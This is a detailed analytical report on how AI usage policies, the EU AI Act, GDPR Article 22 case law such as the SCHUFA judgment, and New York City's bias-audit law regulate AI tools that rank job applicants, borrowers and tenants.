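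The phrase "on the basis of" fits disparate treatment better than disparate impact. An employer's rule against long CV gaps, for instance, may exclude more women than men, but it does not select anyone on the basis of sex. Anthropic also prohibits violations of applicable law, so the employer breaks the policy if the rule is illegal where the employer operates. Anthropic's list of examples is not exhaustive and doesn't mention age, but the prohibition on breaking the law also protects older applicants in the United States.

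Users also may not have a model score people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent". In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic prohibited such scoring even with notification or consent. A landlord who asks Claude to rate each applicant's trustworthiness from old social-media posts now appears to avoid this ban if he tells the applicants, although separate rules on tracking people and on housing recommendations may still apply. Anthropic is stricter about systems that infer emotions, which it prohibits except for medical or safety reasons. An employer therefore may not use Claude to judge from a video interview how enthusiastic a candidate feels.

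### What the conditions gain and lose

Applicants have gained more from the change from a ban to conditions than it might seem. The 2023 ban covered automated decisions by businesses, so a recruiter could still glance at Claude's ranking and click "approve". The new conditions cover the ranking itself and apply to private individuals too. Applicants also get a notice, which they did not under the ban. Employers and lenders can now use Claude where it might help, such as in finding relevant experience that a tired reader would miss.

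Applicants have most clearly lost protection where Claude applies a fixed rule. In 2023, Anthropic prohibited automated decisions about eligibility for housing, so a letting agency was not allowed to have Claude refuse everyone below an income threshold. Now it can do so without a reviewer and without telling anyone. A simple threshold is less likely than a free-form judgement to produce strange results, but Claude can still misread a payslip, and the applicant will not know to question the decision.

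Human review is as hard for Anthropic to verify as it is for OpenAI, and users do not have to record the review, name the reviewer or send Anthropic confirmation. Compliance with the earlier ban was also hard to verify, because a business could always claim that a person had made the final decision. But in 2023 an agent that judged applicants and sent rejections by itself was a fairly clear breach. Now Anthropic would also need to know whether a qualified person had approved the rejections before they were sent.

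Notices are easier to check because people outside the employer can see them. An applicant can keep the email, and a journalist can apply for a job and read the form. However, the absence of a notice proves little, since the employer may not have used AI.

In 2024, Anthropic reserved the right to restrict users if it learned that they had violated its usage policy. It can now warn them, limit their access or close their accounts if it suspects a violation. For instance, it could question an employer whose account ranks 5,000 candidates and sends the rejections within a minute, since nobody could have reviewed them in that time. If the employer waited until the next morning to send the rejections, it would be hard to tell from the timing whether anyone had read the files.

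## The EU AI Act's high-risk class for hiring and credit

OpenAI and Anthropic can enforce their usage policies only against their own customers, whereas public authorities enforce the European Union's AI Act with fines. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks CVs or scores borrowers. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027.

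The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its professional activities. A firm that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both.

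### How a hiring or credit tool becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job adverts, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers systems for managing existing workers, including those used for decisions on their terms of work, promotion and dismissal. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud.

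Providers have to classify a system before selling it, based on what they intend it to do. A tool for ranking applicants is high-risk even if no employer has used it yet.

The most detailed guide to the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission took comments until July 23 and plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

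Under the European Commission's broad interpretation of point 4(a), a tool is covered if it "appreciably influences" the decision about who gets the job, even if it does not make that decision. One of the Commission's examples is a matching tool that gives recruiters a list of the top five candidates. The recruiters can override the list, but the tool is still high-risk because they rely mainly on its rankings. OpenAI's usage policy allows some uses only if a human reviews them, whereas the Act requires human oversight because a tool is high-risk, and that oversight cannot remove the high-risk label.

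A hiring tool can be high-risk even if it applies fixed criteria. The Commission counts a tool as high-risk if it searches CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's own criteria, such as years of experience. An employer who relies on Anthropic's exclusion for fixed rules could therefore still have duties under EU law. The Act probably doesn't cover a simple spreadsheet filter that hides applicants without a driving licence, because the filter doesn't infer anything and so isn't an AI system. A language model is an AI system even when it applies the same rule.

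Point 4(a) also protects freelancers. If a website uses AI to rank self-employed tradespeople for customers, the Commission considers the system high-risk because the ranking affects who gets work. But a tool that helps an applicant tailor her own CV is not on the high-risk list, even if it improves her chances, because the employer does not control it.

The credit entry is narrower because it covers only natural persons (individuals, not companies). The Commission counts sole traders as individuals, but one of its examples seems to contradict this. In that example, a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. A self-employed plumber whose loan application is scored only on his business accounts would then fall outside the entry, even though he would be personally liable for the debt. The final version should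 resolve this.

### Private tenancies are not on the list

Annex III does not mention private tenant screening. Point 5 covers public benefits, credit, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. The European Commission treats the Annex III list as exhaustive, so a tool that ranks applicants for a flat is not high-risk just because losing a home is as serious as losing a job.

Some tenant screening may still count as high-risk under the credit entry. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, justify that entry partly by the effect of credit scores on access to housing. A system that produces credit scores is therefore high-risk even if its customers are letting agencies. A "tenant reliability" score is a less clear case. It is probably a credit score if the system bases it on debts and missed payments, but probably not if the system uses references from previous landlords and complaints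 about noise. A landlord who only buys a finished score from a credit bureau may not be a deployer, because the bureau runs the system.

Social housing may fall under point 5(a), which covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. The recitals include housing assistance in this category. A city that uses AI to decide who qualifies for a subsidised flat could therefore have duties that a private landlord does not.

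The high-risk rules don't entitle applicants for most private tenancies to notice or an explanation. EU data-protection law still applies, as do discrimination laws, including an EU directive that prohibits racial discrimination in housing. Anthropic's notice and review requirements go further than the AI Act because they cover private landlords. The Commission can add uses to Annex III if they fall within one of its eight areas and pose a comparable risk, and private tenancies would fit reasonably well under "essential private services".

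### The exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing those decisions absent proper human review, or prepares for an assessment. In each case, the system should not materially influence the outcome.

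The European Commission gives several examples of hiring systems that are exempt from the high-risk class. Systems that check applicants' bar membership numbers against the official register or schedule interviews are exempt because they perform narrow procedural tasks. A system that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is also exempt. The Commission calls this a procedural task but cites the condition on preparatory tasks. An audit of past hiring decisions can be exempt as pattern detection if the data are anonymous and the audit does not affect current applicants.

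Small changes in what a tool does can remove the exemption. A tool is exempt if it writes a job description from the tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen. It becomes high-risk if it chooses the qualifications itself, because it then affects who can get the job.

Summaries of applicants are hard to classify. The Commission considers sorting degrees into standard categories preparatory, but a "competence profile" that affects shortlisting high-risk. A summary that lists an applicant's previous jobs may therefore be exempt, while one that describes her as strong in logistics but weak in management probably isn't.

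A provider also can't avoid the rules by dividing its product into parts. Suppose one component reads CVs, another scores them and a third emails applicants. The first and third might be exempt as separate products, but the Commission treats all three as one system if together they influence the decision. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a series of linked steps.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability. A tool that ranks CVs by suitability profiles the applicants, so it would be high-risk even if its provider could show that the ranking was only preparatory. Sorting people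 by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because the system may not draw any conclusion about them.

The rule makes sense because the exemptions are for systems that add little to the substance of a decision, and a profile is itself a judgement about the person. A recruiter who has read "low fit" next to a name will find it hard to assess that applicant afresh. The rule also protects people other than applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics.

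The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the amending law reduced the information providers must register but kept registration mandatory. An authority can demand the provider's assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

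### What providers and deployers must do

Once the duties apply, the seller of a CV-ranking tool and the employer who uses it will have to take different steps.

| Duty | Who | Example for a CV-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | The seller tests whether the tool marks down people with career breaks, and corrects it if so |
| Data quality (Article 10) | Provider | A seller that trained the tool on one company's past hires checks whether nearly all of them were men |
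| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider | The seller records how the tool calculates its scores and how accurate they were in tests |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | The tool shows the part of the CV behind each score and lets the recruiter change the order |
| Competent oversight (Article 26) | Deployer | The employer assigns a trained recruiter who has authority to overrule the ranking |
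| Monitoring and records (Article 26) | Deployer | The employer watches for errors, such as misread dates, and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Information for workers (Article 26) | Deployer | Before the tool ranks staff for an internal vacancy, the employer tells them and their representatives |
| Information for applicants (Article 26) | Deployer | The employer tells all ten applicants that it is using the tool on them |
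| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | The employer tells a rejected applicant who asks what role the ranking played and what the main elements of the decision were |

Providers of hiring and credit tools check their own compliance and don't need approval from an outside body. This is cheaper and faster than an independent assessment, but the first outsider to examine the documentation may be an authority investigating a complaint.

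Testing for bias can require sensitive data, because a provider can't easily find out whether its tool ranks ethnic minorities lower without knowing people's ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The Omnibus gives deployers similar permission but does not require them to test for bias.

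Article 14 is more specific about human oversight than OpenAI's or Anthropic's policy. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An employer who gives a manager only ten minutes to approve forty recommendations has given her little support, even if she has the training and authority.

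An applicant may need both the notice and the explanation to find a mistake. Suppose the tool misreads her dates and undercounts her experience. She learns from the notice that AI took part, so she has a reason to ask about it. If the employer then explains that her short experience counted against her, she can spot the mistake. But Article 86 does not require the employer to correct it or reconsider her application. The right to an explanation covers only decisions that affect her legally or in a similarly significant way, and that she believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Article 22 of the GDPR has separate rules on decisions that software makes alone.

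Article 27 also requires a bank to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it to score borrowers. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. For example, it might find that the system gives low scores to recent immigrants because they have short credit histories. The bank must report the results to the market surveillance authority. Under the Omnibus, it can reuse relevant parts of an assessment it has already done under data-protection law.

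Private employers generally do not need this assessment for a CV-ranking tool. Public employers do, and so do private organisations that provide public services.

### When a general-purpose assistant counts as a hiring system

A CV-ranking tool has an obvious purpose, but assistants like ChatGPT and Claude have many uses. Whether such an assistant is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation.

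The European Commission also considers contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these documents describe an assistant as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. This applies especially when the assistant is capable of the use and the provider could reasonably foresee it. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes hiring is not enough if the provider's advertising shows recruiters using the product.

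The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly mention human resources and recruitment in their marketing. It warns that these providers may not be able to avoid the high-risk label by excluding these uses in their terms.

Anthropic would find it especially hard to argue that it excludes hiring, because its conditions for ranking candidates show that it expects some customers to use Claude this way. OpenAI's human-review clause also implies that customers may use ChatGPT in hiring if they review the results, and OpenAI's stricter terms for individuals don't apply to business accounts. Under the Commission's interpretation, both assistants would probably be high-risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have the provider's duties for them.

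xAI's flat ban on high-stakes automated decisions comes closer to an exclusion, but a recruiter who chooses from a ranking can argue that the decision isn't automated. To exclude hiring clearly, a developer would have to prohibit customers from using the assistant to evaluate applicants at all.

The Commission's approach therefore gives developers an incentive to return to outright bans. The conditions that replaced Anthropic's ban protect applicants, but they make it harder for Anthropic to deny that hiring is an intended use. A developer that bans the use of its model in hiring, and says so in all its materials, has a better chance of avoiding the provider's duties, even if some recruiters ignore the ban.

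There are good arguments against the Commission's interpretation. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider has specified, and a provider that doesn't mention hiring has not specified it. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose. If a use could become intended merely because the provider should have foreseen it, the two categories would be hard to tell apart. Article 25 also has a rule for people who turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, and that rule would rarely apply if nearly all such systems were already high-risk.

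However, a narrow interpretation would leave a large gap, because the deployer's duties in Article 26 apply only to high-risk systems. If an assistant isn't high-risk, a recruiter who asks it for the best three of ten CVs may not have to tell the applicants anything, while a recruiter who buys a specialised tool for the same task must inform them. The developer could also earn money from recruiters without testing the assistant for hiring. The Commission's position is strongest when a developer's own documents discuss hiring, as Anthropic's do.

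### How an employer can become the provider

An employer may use an AI assistant to rank applicants even though the assistant's developer clearly and consistently excludes hiring from its permitted uses. Under Article 25(1), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer would then have to manage the system's risks, document how it works and assess its compliance, in addition to meeting a deployer's duties.

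The employer could hardly do this without the original provider's help, because it did not train the model and doesn't know what data went into it. The AI Act requires the original provider to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations, and access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores a clear exclusion therefore takes on the provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them, which in effect bans most employers from using the system this way.

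It is less clear how much an employer must do to change a system's purpose. If a company writes standing instructions for ranking CVs, connects the assistant to its applications inbox and gives all its recruiters access, it has in effect built a hiring tool. A recruiter who just pastes in ten CVs one afternoon has arguably misused the assistant without changing its purpose, since the Act defines that purpose by the provider's documents. On that reading, the applicants would have no protection under the high-risk rules, and companies could avoid Article 25 by leaving each recruiter to type her own request. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

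A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model and markets it for hiring under its own name is the tool's provider. The company that supplies the model must agree in writing to give the start-up the information and technical access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Omnibus added fines for companies that break these rules on cooperation.

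It also gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive authority over providers that develop both the model and the system built on it, with some exceptions for other sectors. The Office would therefore supervise OpenAI for ChatGPT, while national authorities would supervise the employers who use ChatGPT. If a national authority suspects that an assistant breaks the rules, it can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

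### The delay to December 2027

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on November 19, 2025, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the high-risk duties would have started. The classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers, including Articles 6, 14, 25, 26 and 27, now apply from December 2, 2027. The Omnibus did not change the hiring and credit entries in Annex III, the four exemptions, or the wording of Articles 14, 26 and 86.

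Article 86, the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Read alone, it has applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a hiring tool high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The Omnibus also exempts organisations using older systems from nearly all of the Act unless the design of those systems changes significantly. An applicant who demanded an explanation under Article 86 today would therefore probably fail.

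The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards, official guidance and national enforcement authorities were all late. Standards matter because the Act describes many duties in general terms. It requires training data to be sufficiently representative but doesn't say how a seller of hiring software should measure this. Without a standard, a small company might pay for unnecessary tests or omit one that an authority later expects. The Act required the Commission to publish its guidance on classification by February 2, 2026, but even the draft did not appear until May.

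The main argument against the delay is that applicants must wait another sixteen months for protections that mostly don't depend on technical standards. An employer can tell people that it uses AI, or assign a trained recruiter to check the AI's ranking, without waiting for a standard. Parliament and the Council could have postponed the provider's technical duties and kept the original date for these simpler deployer duties. The delay also penalises companies that prepared for the original date, since their competitors can now postpone the same costs.

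The delay matters more because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. If a company sells the first copy of a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and an employer buys the same tool in 2030, neither the company nor the employer would have the high-risk duties unless the tool's design had changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

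Many AI products change too often to keep the exemption for long. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change, although the Omnibus does not specify this. But the exemption gives companies a reason to postpone improvements, including those that would make a ranking fairer. The case for delaying the provider's duties is fairly strong, because companies need to know what to test. The case for delaying the notice to applicants is much weaker, because an employer could quickly add it to its application form.

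### Prohibitions and fines

The delay does not affect the bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2, 2025. One of them prohibits employers from using AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly and attributes the concern about emotion recognition to the weak bargaining position of workers and job candidates. A tool that judges an applicant's enthusiasm from her face in a video interview is therefore very likely illegal, even if a recruiter checks the result.

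The Commission distinguishes emotion recognition based on biometric data, such as facial expressions, movements or typing patterns, from the analysis of written text. Using an assistant to judge enthusiasm from a cover letter therefore probably doesn't break the ban on emotion recognition, but the assistant may be high-risk because it is evaluating a candidate.

Article 5 also prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership or sexual orientation. An employer may not, for example, use AI to guess applicants' ethnicity from their photos. The ban on social scoring applies to private companies as well as governments, so it could protect some renters. A letting agency might break it by scoring people on years of unrelated social-media posts and refusing flats to those who score badly.

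The maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers, it is €15 million or 3%, and for giving authorities false information, €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this lower maximum to somewhat larger companies, except for prohibited practices.

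The €15 million maximum fine covers an employer's failure to notify applicants under Article 26, but the provision that sets it does not list Articles 27 and 86. Penalties for a bank that skips its impact assessment (Article 27) or an employer that refuses to explain a rejection (Article 86) will therefore depend mainly on national law. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives a rejected applicant no right to compensation.

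## The SCHUFA judgment on when a score counts as a decision

The AI Act's duties for hiring and credit tools won't apply until December 2027, but Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally decides. The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off at the end.

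### What Article 22 prohibits

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no applicant invokes it. The duty falls on the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data.

The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting "without any human intervention" as examples of automated decisions. But Article 22 isn't limited to particular sectors, so it also covers private tenancies, which the AI Act's high-risk class mostly leaves out. It also doesn't require the software to be AI. If a landlord has software refuse everyone who earns less than three times the rent, Article 22 appears to apply, although Anthropic's usage policy doesn't require a reviewer for a fixed rule like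 this.

There are three exceptions. A controller may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

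The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as health, religion or trade-union membership. An automated decision may rely on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in either case only with safeguards. This is difficult in hiring because CVs often contain sensitive data. If an applicant spent three years as a union representative, a tool that processes her whole CV will process that detail too, and the employer may not know whether it affected her ranking.

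### OQ's loan application

SCHUFA sells lenders information about consumers' creditworthiness, including scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. It calculates a score by assigning the person to a group with similar characteristics and assuming she will behave as its members did.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

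OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the SCHUFA score was itself an automated decision under the GDPR because it met three conditions. First, there had to be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its recitals say a decision "may include a measure", so the Court read the term broadly enough to include calculating a score. Second, the decision had to be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people, and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated. Third, the decision had to affect the applicant significantly. The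 Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to refusal in almost all cases, and the Court of Justice relied on that finding.

Under this reasoning, the loan officer's actions matter mainly as evidence of how much the score affects applicants. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, SCHUFA and the bank could say that a person had made it. But if the score is the decision, SCHUFA has already made it without her.

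### The gap between the agency and the bank

The Court was worried that applicants would otherwise be unable to get an explanation of their scores. A controller that makes an automated decision must give the applicant meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Companies could also avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, with one calculating the score and another applying it.

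The judgment meant that SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions, not that its business was illegal. The Wiesbaden court saw only one possible basis in national law, paragraph 31 of Germany's data-protection act, and seriously doubted that it was sufficient because it regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

Oddly, the judgment makes the legal status of a score depend on what the agency's customers do with it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, while the other reads the whole file and uses the score only to settle close cases. SCHUFA has probably made an automated decision for the first bank but not for the second, and it may not know how each bank uses the score. The remedy is also awkward, because SCHUFA can have an employee recheck a score but only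 the bank can grant the loan.

The Court also didn't specify how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, an article by Lölfing and Boardman for the law firm Bird & Bird, paraphrases the test as relying heavily on the score, which is no more exact. Refusal in almost all cases is enough, but it is unclear whether refusal in two-thirds of cases would be. It seems that a low score can be decisive even if a high one doesn't guarantee a loan.

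### The explanation an applicant can demand

In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The agency claimed trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

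An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so because it considered the agency's explanation sufficient. The agency had added nothing to that explanation since the ruling. CK went back to court, and her case reached the Court of Justice.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision has a genuine right to an explanation. The controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can contest the result. An expert in the Vienna proceedings had wanted the agency to hand over information including its mathematical formula. The Court decided that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the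 duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

The applicant must be able to understand which of her data the controller used. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. For example, the agency might say that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She could then check whether the agency had her moving date right. I think most people would find this much more useful than a formula, though it would not show whether the agency treats other applicants the same way.

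A controller can no longer refuse all access to information on the ground that it is a trade secret. It must give the information it considers secret to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The judgment also helps applicants who aren't sure that Article 22 applies to them. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data whether or not software made the decision, and the Court of Justice noted that a controller's duties extend to personal data it has generated itself. An applicant can therefore probably ask an employer for what an AI assistant wrote about her. If it credited her with one year of experience instead of five, she can demand a correction, though this doesn't reopen the vacancy.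 She also has rights under the GDPR to go to court and to compensation.

The explanation is harder to provide when a language model did the ranking. A credit agency with a fixed scorecard can calculate exactly what would have changed the result. An employer can ask the model why it ranked someone seventh, but the answer may sound plausible and have little to do with how the model produced the ranking. Rerunning the request with one date changed would be better evidence, although the order can vary between runs even when the request is identical.

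### A recruiter who nearly always follows the ranking

Neither judgment concerned hiring or a general-purpose assistant, so applying them to the recruiter with ten CVs is an inference. If she asks an assistant to rank the applicants for every vacancy and almost always invites the top three, the ranking could meet all three conditions. It evaluates people much as a credit score does. The assistant produces it without anyone else assessing the applicants, and her typing the request doesn't change this, just as it doesn't matter that a person designed SCHUFA's formula. The ranking also largely determines who gets an interview, so an applicant ranked seventh almost never gets one.

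Her employer could answer that the SCHUFA case involved two organisations, and that the Court was closing a gap in legal protection created by that split. Here the same employer requests the ranking and rejects the applicants, so the applicants know whom to ask. A court might then treat the ranking and the rejection as a single decision and ask whether the recruiter played a real part in it.

Article 22 doesn't specify how large that part must be. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes automated processing as taking place "without human intervention". Taken literally, that would let an employer avoid the prohibition by having someone click to approve each decision. The SCHUFA reasoning suggests otherwise, since the Court rejected an interpretation that would have made Article 22 easy to circumvent.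 A manager who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes adds about as little to the decisions as a loan officer who refuses everyone with a low score.

A company that sells applicant scores to many employers is closer to SCHUFA's position, at least if it decides for itself how to use the applicants' data. If it only follows each employer's instructions, the employer is the controller and is mainly responsible.

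Proving reliance would be difficult in either case, because a recruiter can agree with the assistant without relying on it. An employer's records might show that recruiters invited the assistant's top three candidates in 190 of 200 vacancies. A recruiter who read every CV and chose three people before consulting the assistant could agree with it that often, and so could one who opened only the ranking, but only the second would have drawn strongly on it. Logs of which files each recruiter opened, and when, would be better evidence than the agreement rate.

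If Article 22 does apply, the employer needs an exception, and none fits hiring well. An employer with only ten CVs, which a recruiter could read in an hour, would struggle to argue that automation is necessary for an employment contract, though the argument is better with 5,000. Consent is doubtful because it is valid under the GDPR only if given freely, and an applicant may fear that she will be rejected if she refuses. The simplest solution is for the recruiter to assess the applicants herself and use the ranking as one piece of information among several.

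### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a separate part of the legislative package that also postponed the AI Act's duties. Under the proposed Article 22, a controller could automate a decision even if a person could have made it, provided the controller met the article's other conditions. This would weaken the argument that the recruiter could have read the ten CVs instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, wrote that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban and make automated decisions easier.

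The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, seemed to back away from this early in 2026, when a draft compromise appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22 (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). EDRi's assessment covers the earlier draft, so it doesn't show how the October text treats Article 22.

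Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, and it had none by October 25, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. Much is still disputed, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments for its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament. Until an amendment becomes law, Article 22 and the two judgments apply as they stand.

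The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has loosened the rule through 2025 legislation. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that the UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

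## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to publish figures that could show whether a hiring tool rejects women or Black applicants more often than others. The explanation that applicants can demand under EU law can't show this because it concerns only their own cases. Under the New York City law, employers may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. The law does not apply to credit or housing, and it lets employers keep using a tool however bad the audit results are.

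### Which tools need an audit

According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the law covers any process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation. The law applies only if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", so whether a tool needs an audit depends partly on how much the employer relies on it.

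The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) applies the law to a hiring tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer bases 40% of its decision on a tool's score, 40% on experience and 20% on a written test. The tool needs no audit, because its score doesn't outweigh experience. If the employer raises the score's weight to 41% and lowers experience to 39%, the tool needs an audit, although the applicants' chances have barely changed. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, whereas the EU classifies a hiring tool mainly by its intended purpose.

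The recruiter with ten CVs relies on the assistant's output alone if she invites its top three without reading anything else. If she reads every CV and treats the assistant's answer as a second opinion, the law probably doesn't apply. A recruiter who opens only the top 20 of 300 ranked files has rejected the other 280 on the ranking alone, so the law should apply even if she chooses carefully among the 20. The department's example confirms that a tool needs an audit even if the employer uses it only for early screening.

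For the rules to cover a tool, a computer must also have at least partly chosen the inputs and how much each one counts. If a manager decides to deduct ten points for a career gap and a spreadsheet does the subtraction, the spreadsheet needs no audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues point out in *Auditing Work* (2024) that this exempts even tools whose weights someone set by hand in order to discriminate.

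A language model that ranks CVs probably meets this technical test, since a computer set its internal weights in training and the rules list rankings among the covered outputs. An employer could object that the computer must have set the weights to make "the prediction or classification" more accurate. The employer would argue that the developer trained the model to write text, not to predict who will do well in a job. This objection might succeed, but accepting it would exempt some of the most widely available ranking software.

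Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 public comments from January 2023, before the rules became final. They found that civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and the city kept it in the final rules.

### What employers must do

The employer needs an auditor who did not help to develop, distribute or use the tool, does not work for the employer or the vendor, and has no significant financial interest in either. The auditor normally uses historical data, which are records of how the tool treated real applicants. The auditor can use test data only if there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. Employers can share an audit of the same tool as long as each one contributes its own records or has never used the tool.

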